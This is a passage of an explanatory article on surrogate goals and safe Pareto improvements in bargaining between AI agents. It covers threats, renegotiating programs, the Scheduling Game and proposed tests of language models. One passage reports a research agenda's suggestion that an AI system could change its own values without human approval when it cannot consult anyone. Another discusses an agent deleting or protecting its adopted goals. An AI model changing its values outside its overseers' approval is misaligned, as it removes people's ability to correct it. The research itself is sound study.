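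More complicated threats may also have no clear translation. A business could answer a threat of negative advertising by running positive advertisements, but the matching response to burning money is unclear.

### Giving the threatener a reason to switch

A threatener will use the harmless threat only if it believes the agent cares about the surrogate goal. People often judge what others care about by what they do. Someone who regularly avoids danger, for example, shows that she values her life. But Baumann argues in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that a good surrogate goal has no effect on behavior until a threat arrives. The agent could prove the goal is real by spending resources on it, but this would be wasteful.

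Readable code avoids the conflict. A threatener facing a three-step agent would not need to understand how the model makes decisions. It could check that the program correctly translates threats to burn money and then sends them to the same model as real threats, though it would still need assurance that this program is the one that runs. If the threatener remains unconvinced, it will make the real threat and the agent will respond as it would have without the surrogate goal, so the principal is no worse off.

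A threatener that believes the agent has the surrogate goal still has no reason to prefer the harmless threat if both threats give it the same payoff. The principal could create a reason by making its agent slightly less willing to give in to real threats. However, Oesterheld and colleagues warn that this would also change how the agent treats a threatener that overlooks the surrogate goal out of incompetence.

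Another solution is to let the threatener lose less by carrying out the harmless threat. Suppose the agent responds to a threat to burn 0.9 as it would to a threat of the real harm. If it refuses half the time, the threatener's expected payoff is 1.55 from the harmless threat and 1.5 from the real one. In a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements, the Center on Long-Term Risk argues that both sides are then better off. It expects the threatener to raise its demands very slightly at most.

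The principal may not know how large this discount needs to be. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) studies the case where only the threatener knows how much it would lose by carrying out each threat, for example through damage to its reputation. Suppose half of all threateners would lose 0.5 by carrying out the real threat, the other half would lose 1.5, and the principal can't tell them apart. Only those that would lose 1.5 prefer threatening to burn 1. To attract both groups, the agent must respond to threats to burn slightly less than 0.5. But it must then refuse more than 89% of the time to deter such threats from those that would lose 1.5, whereas refusing just over 73% of the time was enough to deter their real threats.

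Some threateners won't switch to the surrogate, however favorable the terms. A finished Punisher program does the real harm whatever the target cares about, so the target has to adopt the surrogate goal before the program's author writes it. A threatener that profits from the real harm also has no reason to burn money instead.

### The temptation to refuse more often

Once a threat has arrived, the principal loses least if its agent pays when the threat is real and refuses when the threat is to burn money. The principal therefore has a reason to adopt a surrogate goal and then make its agent tougher.

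If the agent becomes tougher only towards harmless threats, threateners will go back to real ones. But suppose it now refuses both kinds 75% of the time instead of 50%. A threatener that compares how the agent responds to each kind will find no difference, yet its expected payoff has fallen from 1.5 to 0.25. The threatener could respond by committing to make real threats against any agent that used a surrogate goal to drive a harder bargain.

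The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this problem to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. In its agenda, the Center expects other agents to cooperate only if doing so does not encourage higher demands. One answer is for the principal to adopt the surrogate goal first and let the agent choose its refusal rate afterwards. The agent sees burning money as a loss of 8, so it has no more reason to refuse than before. If the principal instead fixes the refusal rate first, knowing a surrogate goal will follow, it can set a high rate without risking anything.

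For this reason, surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. Developers could accidentally prevent such early adoption. The agenda describes a hypothetical rule that forbids an AI system from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems killed everyone, no one could approve a surrogate goal. The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't consult anyone.

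The agent may also want to undo the change. Once Alice truly cares about the sphere, she has a reason to protect herself from threats to make one, either by adopting another surrogate goal or by deleting the first. Baumann reports that Yudkowsky rejected a similar idea on these grounds. Baumann answers that Alice could also care about keeping her new goals, though he admits it's unclear how to build this in. A policy-level agent would not need to change its goals, because it could treat threats to make spheres as serious if that were the best policy.

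However, Refuser may be a better policy still. Against a threatener that reads code before deciding, Payer with a surrogate goal still loses 4, while Refuser loses nothing. So even if a surrogate goal improves on an agent's default policy, the principal may have a better option. Oesterheld has raised this as a gap in the justification for safe Pareto improvements. One response is to look for changes that improve any policy the principal might choose. A surrogate goal can help even Refuser, which would refuse both kinds of threat. A threatener that misread Refuser's code and expected payment would have a reason to choose the cheaper, harmless threat, so the principal would lose nothing instead of 8.

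### Whether threats become more frequent

A surrogate goal can also attract threats that nobody would otherwise have made. Making a platinum sphere is legal, unlike making a death threat. A threatener that avoids death threats because it fears the police or dislikes hurting people may still be willing to burn money.

The discount that persuades threateners to switch has the same effect. Refusing 81% of the time is enough to deter real threats, but a threatener that has to burn only 0.9 still gains 0.03 on average. The agent can restore deterrence by refusing about 82% of the time, but a bigger discount requires a higher refusal rate.

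The principal can gain from a surrogate goal even if it attracts more threats. If its agent refuses half the time, each real threat lowers the principal's payoff by 6 on average and each harmless one by 2, so the principal gains as long as threats become less than three times as frequent. At a refusal rate of 80%, the limit is nine times. But if the agent always pays, any increase in threats leaves the principal worse off.

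The principal could try to make the harmless threat less attractive than the real one, but threateners would then have a reason to punish it for adopting the surrogate goal. Baumann points out that they would aim this punishment at the principal's original goals. He therefore wants the surrogate goal to change the attractiveness of threats as little as possible, even when circumstances change. For example, advances in mining could make platinum spheres cheap. Burning money avoids this problem if the amount keeps pace with how bad the real harm would be, which the principal still has to estimate.

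Choosing a surrogate goal is harder when one harm would hurt several people. Alice's relatives also want her to live, so Bob can put pressure on the whole family by threatening her life. If each relative chooses a different surrogate goal, a threat against one of these goals puts pressure on only one person, and Bob may prefer to threaten Alice's life. If people with only partly similar goals share a surrogate goal, each may end up making concessions to stop threats meant for someone else. Baumann would like surrogate goals to overlap exactly as much as the original goals do. But people might prefer an unusual surrogate goal that attracts fewer threats, and he doesn't know how they could coordinate on the right ones.

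## Programs that renegotiate after demands clash

A surrogate goal has to be in place before anyone makes a threat. Programs that read each other's code can limit the damage later, when they detect that their demands clash and that another outcome would be better for both players. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) designed programs that do this and asked whether players would want to submit them.

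The players here, unlike the principals in Oesterheld and Conitzer's theory, assign probabilities to what others will do, and each submits the program with the highest expected payoff. Such a player might decline even a safe Pareto improvement because it fears that its willingness to take part would make others bargain harder.

### The Scheduling Game

Alice and Bob each have an AI assistant arrange a meeting between them. They meet only if both assistants pick the same slot. Alice likes slot 1 best and Bob likes slot 2 best, but both would rather meet in slot 3 than not at all.

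| What the assistants pick | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pick slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both pick slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both pick slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Two different slots | 0 | 0 |

The assistants can read each other's code, but this doesn't ensure that they meet. One program, *Insister*, always picks its owner's favorite slot. Another, *Yielder*, picks the other person's favorite slot if the other program's text is exactly Insister's, and otherwise picks its owner's favorite.

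If Alice submits Insister, she gets 3 against Yielder and 0 against Insister. Any other program gets her at most 1 against either of them. So if she thinks Bob will submit one of the two, and that the probability of Yielder is above one third, Insister is her best choice. Bob is in the same position. If both are this optimistic, both submit Insister and get 0.

Both programs read each other's code correctly, and both players chose well given what they expected, but they were wrong about each other. Game theorists call this a subjective equilibrium, in which each player's program is the best one given that player's beliefs, even if those beliefs are false. DiGiovanni and colleagues use this concept instead of Nash equilibrium to study what happens when players guess wrong.

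### A program that renegotiates

Each player can wrap its original program, now called the default, in a second program that looks for something better after a clash.

```
Renegotiator(opponent):
    if opponent is also a renegotiation program:
        outcome = result of my default against opponent's default
        if we both replace outcome with the same improvement:
            play my part in the improvement
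        else:
            play my part in outcome
    else:
        do what my default does against opponent
```

The program first checks whether its opponent renegotiates too. If so, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other. If both defaults are Insister, Alice's assistant would pick slot 1 and Bob's slot 2, and each player would get 0. Each program also contains a rule that replaces bad outcomes with better ones. If both rules replace a mismatch with slot 3, the assistants pick slot 3 and each player gets 1. If the rules disagree, or the opponent doesn't renegotiate, the program plays its default.

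Renegotiation can improve the outcome even if it doesn't produce a peaceful deal. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives the example of two AI systems negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands half, while the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get that. If both renegotiate, they still make the same demands, but when these clash they fight for control without the device.

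Wrapping both players' default programs can't leave either player worse off, whatever the defaults are. But Alice has to decide whether to wrap her own program without knowing what Bob will do. If she compares plain Insister with a wrapped version of it, there are three cases.

- Bob's program doesn't renegotiate. Her wrapped program then acts just as Insister would, and she gets the same payoff, provided Bob's program also treats the two alike.
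- Bob's program renegotiates but has a different improvement in mind. Both programs play their defaults, and again her payoff is the same.
- Bob's program has the same improvement in mind. She gets at least as much as before.

Alice never loses by wrapping her program, so her expected payoff is at least as high whatever probabilities she gives to the three cases.

The proviso in the first case is a substantive assumption, because it requires players to be certain that nobody punishes renegotiation. DiGiovanni and colleagues find it implausible that Bob would respond differently to two programs that respond identically to him. Yet Yielder, taken literally, does this, because it gives way only to the exact text of Insister. It would hold out against the wrapped version, and Alice would get 0 instead of 3. To satisfy the assumption, Yielder would have to look inside the wrapper and give way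 to any program whose default is Insister.

### Disagreement about the improvement

Alice might want to replace a clash with slot 1, and Bob might want to replace it with slot 2. They would then be back at (0, 0) because they disagree about what should replace the clash. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's summary of the 2025 paper's argument, gives the example of two countries that would both rather hold a lottery for a territory than fight over it. One will accept only a lottery weighted by each side's chance of winning the war, while the other will accept only one with equal odds.

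DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution, in which each program names a set of acceptable outcomes instead of one. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks a shared outcome that no other shared outcome improves on. Otherwise the programs play their defaults. The sets can include lotteries, such as a fair draw between slots 1 and 2, which is worth 2 to each player.

Suppose that after a clash Alice accepts any outcome that gives Bob at most 1. The best of these for her is (3, 1). If Bob accepts only outcomes that give her at most 1, they meet in slot 3 and get (1, 1). If he also accepts (3, 1), she gets her favorite slot. She no longer has to guess which improvement he will name.

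The players have no reason to bargain over the rule that picks an outcome from the overlap, because they can reach the same results under any rule. A player who dislikes the rule can shrink its own set until the overlap contains only the outcome it was aiming for. The players still have to use the same rule, just as they have to use a programming language that both can read.

A fixed set has another drawback. Suppose Alice is stricter and accepts only outcomes that give Bob at most 0.5. The best of these for her is (1.5, 0.5), where they meet in slot 1 half the time and don't meet otherwise. Should she add (1, 1) to her set?

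| Bob accepts | Alice's payoff without (1, 1) | Alice's payoff with (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Only outcomes that give him at least 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Anything better than no meeting | 1.5 | 1 or 1.5, depending on the rule |

She wants to add it against the first Bob but not the second. She can if her program reads Bob's before forming its set. The paper calls this conditional set-valued renegotiation.

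### The guaranteed payoff

An outcome is efficient if no other outcome would make one player better off without making the other worse off. In the Scheduling Game, the efficient outcomes are slot 1, slot 2 and lotteries between them. Alice's worst efficient outcome is slot 2 and Bob's is slot 1, and each gives that player a payoff of 1. The paper's main theorem guarantees each player at least their worst efficient payoff, here (1, 1). DiGiovanni and colleagues call this pair the Pareto meet minimum, following the economist Matthew Rabin, who found a similar guarantee for players who know each other's strategies.

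To secure the guaranteed minimum, each program works out what it would otherwise get against this opponent, then adds outcomes to its set. In each added outcome, the other player gets exactly its guaranteed minimum, or what it would have got anyway if that is more. The program's own player gets at least its minimum, and no less than it would have got anyway. After a clash at (0, 0), Alice adds everything from (1, 1) to (3, 1), and Bob adds everything from (1, 1) to (1, 3). The two ranges share only (1, 1), so each player gets at least 1.

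Adding these outcomes is safe for Alice as long as Bob's program doesn't become less generous in response. If his set contains none of them, the result stays the same, and if it contains some, the result is at least as good for both players as before. The second case requires a rule that never makes anyone worse off when the players add outcomes that both like at least as much as the old result. Bob can reason the same way, so both have reason to extend their sets without consulting each other or agreeing on what is fair. According to the Center's summary, Yudkowsky's 2013 procedure also guarantees this minimum if both players use it, but he did not prove that each would choose to.

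In the threat game, the efficient outcomes run from (0, 0) to (4, −4), so the guarantee is 0 for the threatener and −4 for the target. If Punisher and Refuser clash and both renegotiate in this way, the players get (0, −4) instead of (−1, −8). They can achieve this if the target pays with probability 1/9 and the threatener does harm with probability 4/9. This outcome is still inefficient, but the target does no worse than if it had paid, and the threatener does no worse than if it had made no threat.

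The target's protection depends on how much it can hand over. If it could hand over up to 7, one of the efficient outcomes would leave it with −7, and the guarantee would save it only 1. If it could hand over 8 or more, the guarantee would not protect it at all. The guarantee helps most when conflict is worse than giving in to any possible demand, as in the Center's example of mutual nuclear destruction.

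### Why the guarantee goes no higher

A fair draw between slots 1 and 2 would give Alice and Bob 2 each, but they don't add it because Bob might otherwise have been willing to accept (3, 1). If he reads that Alice would also accept (2, 2), he does better to remove (3, 1) from his set, and she gets 2 instead of 3. The range from (1, 1) to (3, 1) doesn't give him this incentive, because he gets exactly 1 everywhere in it.

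More rounds of renegotiation, each starting from the result of the last, may not solve this problem. Suppose Alice expects Bob to offer her nearly 3 by the final round, provided she concedes a little each time. She will then concede as little as she can. If Bob expects the same of her, ten rounds in which each player gains 0.01 will take them only to (1.1, 1.1). DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that this can happen with any number of rounds. In bargaining games where the players can't both have their favorite outcome, some beliefs consistent with the theorem's assumptions leave them arbitrarily close to the guaranteed minimum.

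These beliefs are extreme, and players with more modest expectations might well agree on (2, 2). The theorem identifies only the minimum that players can count on without knowing more about each other's beliefs, and doesn't predict that they will end up there.

### Holding out because of the fallback

The theorem's most doubtful assumption is that Bob's program won't become less generous when Alice extends her set. The added outcomes give him nothing to hold out for, but they do give him something to fall back on if he holds out and fails. Suppose Bob can settle for the fair draw and get 2, or insist on slot 2, which Alice accepts with probability r. If her refusal leaves them with no meeting, insisting is worth 3r to him, and he should do it only if r is above 2/3. If her refusal leads to (1, 1), insisting is worth

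3r + (1 − r) = 1 + 2r,

and he should do it once r is above 1/2.

DiGiovanni accepts this objection, which he credits to Lukas Finnveden, and writes that the published algorithm should be reworked. Alice's program currently offers the fallback to any program of the right type, however hard that program bargains. Under the proposed repair, her program would offer it only to a program that doesn't bargain harder because of the offer. Bob would then lose the fallback by holding out, and the threshold would return to 2/3. The repair looks straightforward to DiGiovanni, but he hasn't yet confirmed it formally.

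The repair would require Alice to work out from Bob's code what his program would have demanded if she had offered no fallback, as well as what it demands now. If agents can't verify such hypothetical behavior, a surrogate goal may be easier to trust. An owner could give the goal to an AI system and leave all the bargaining to it, and the other side would only have to check that the system's goals had changed.

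Bob might also ignore the details of Alice's program and look only at whether she renegotiates at all, perhaps because he fears that an opponent could exploit a program that reacts to fine details. If he doesn't renegotiate himself, he could demand more from everyone who does, on the theory that they will give in more easily. Alice would then do worse by wrapping her default program in renegotiation, even though the wrapped program treats Bob exactly as the default would.

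### Ties, readable code and programs that halt

The proofs show that players never lose by renegotiating, but not that they gain. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore assume that players choose to renegotiate when it makes no difference to their expected payoff. This assumption is often mild, because any chance of a clash that both programs would resolve in the same way makes renegotiation strictly better. But if Alice is certain that Bob will yield, she expects no clash, and even the slight extra effort of writing the longer program would deter her. This matters because overconfident players are the most likely to need renegotiation.

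The same assumption affects how much players add to their sets. Alice could add only (3, 1) and Bob only (1, 3), and a clash would still leave them with nothing. Adding the whole range is strictly better for Alice only if she sees some chance that Bob will accept (1, 1) but not (3, 1).

Each program must also recognize that the other renegotiates, find the other's default, and read the rule the other uses to form its set. The paper assumes that programs can do this without error and leaves less exact reading to later work. It also assumes that both players know all the payoffs, though the authors expect that DiGiovanni and Clifton's method of conditional disclosure could relax this assumption.

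Finally, every program has to finish running. This isn't guaranteed, because Alice's set depends on how Bob forms his, and his depends on how she forms hers. Two carelessly written programs could each wait forever for the other, like two programs that simulate each other. The paper assumes that all the programs halt, as is usual in work on program games.

### When a safety net invites demands

In the theorem, the players submit their programs independently, so Alice's choice to renegotiate can't influence what Bob submits. An agent that announces its commitment first, however, may hope to change what others commit to. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the core of the argument holds without independent submission, but he wants to check it more carefully.

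Renegotiation could make threats worthwhile in the threat game. Suppose the threatener thinks there is only a one in ten chance that the target will pay. Without renegotiation, Punisher earns 0.1 × 4 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.5 on average, so the threatener submits Peaceful and the target gets 0. If the threatener knows that the target will renegotiate up to the guaranteed minimum, the threatener gets 0 instead of −1 when the target refuses. Punisher then earns 0.4 on average, so the threatener submits it, and the target gets −4 whether it pays or refuses.

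Once Punisher is in place, renegotiating saves 4 units for a target that refuses. But if the threatener reads the target's code first, the target would do better not to renegotiate on these terms. A surrogate goal weakens deterrence much less than renegotiating does, because the threatener still loses 1 unit when it has to burn its own money after a refusal.

DiGiovanni describes two conditions an agent might impose before taking part in a safe Pareto improvement. Participation independence requires the other side to make the same demands as it would if the agent did not take part. Foreknowledge independence requires the other side to make the same demands as it would if it knew in advance that the agent would not take part. In his example, an agent demands 60% of a pie whether or not its counterpart takes part, but would have demanded only 50% had it known that the counterpart would stay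 out. The 60% demand meets the first condition but fails the second.

The threatener above can do the same. If it must submit its program without seeing the target's, it submits Punisher whatever the target has chosen, but it would have submitted Peaceful if it had expected no renegotiation. When players submit programs independently, participation independence and the assumptions about punishment are enough to make each player willing to take part. DiGiovanni finds the case for foreknowledge independence less clear, though he notes that some researchers consider it important. The threat game supports those researchers' view, since participation independence alone doesn't protect the target from a threat that is profitable only because the threatener expects renegotiation.

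### Tests on current AI systems

The agenda also includes proposed tests of whether current language models would keep safe Pareto improvements available. Some would check whether models endorse irreversible commitments without considering alternatives, or fail to suggest a safe Pareto improvement where one would clearly help. Others would check whether a model that has read the definition can recognize an example, and whether it rejects good proposals because it has misunderstood the other side's incentives. The first tests would be simple conversations, and later ones would have AI agents negotiate with each other through subagents.

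DiGiovanni says that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of bargaining prompts, and that it is uncertain how much we can learn about future models from current ones. His informal impression is that the models he and his colleagues have tried are mostly poor at reasoning about these concepts, even with plenty of background material. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that correcting the failures is risky, because a model trained to avoid hasty commitments might also put off the commitments that safe Pareto improvements depend on.
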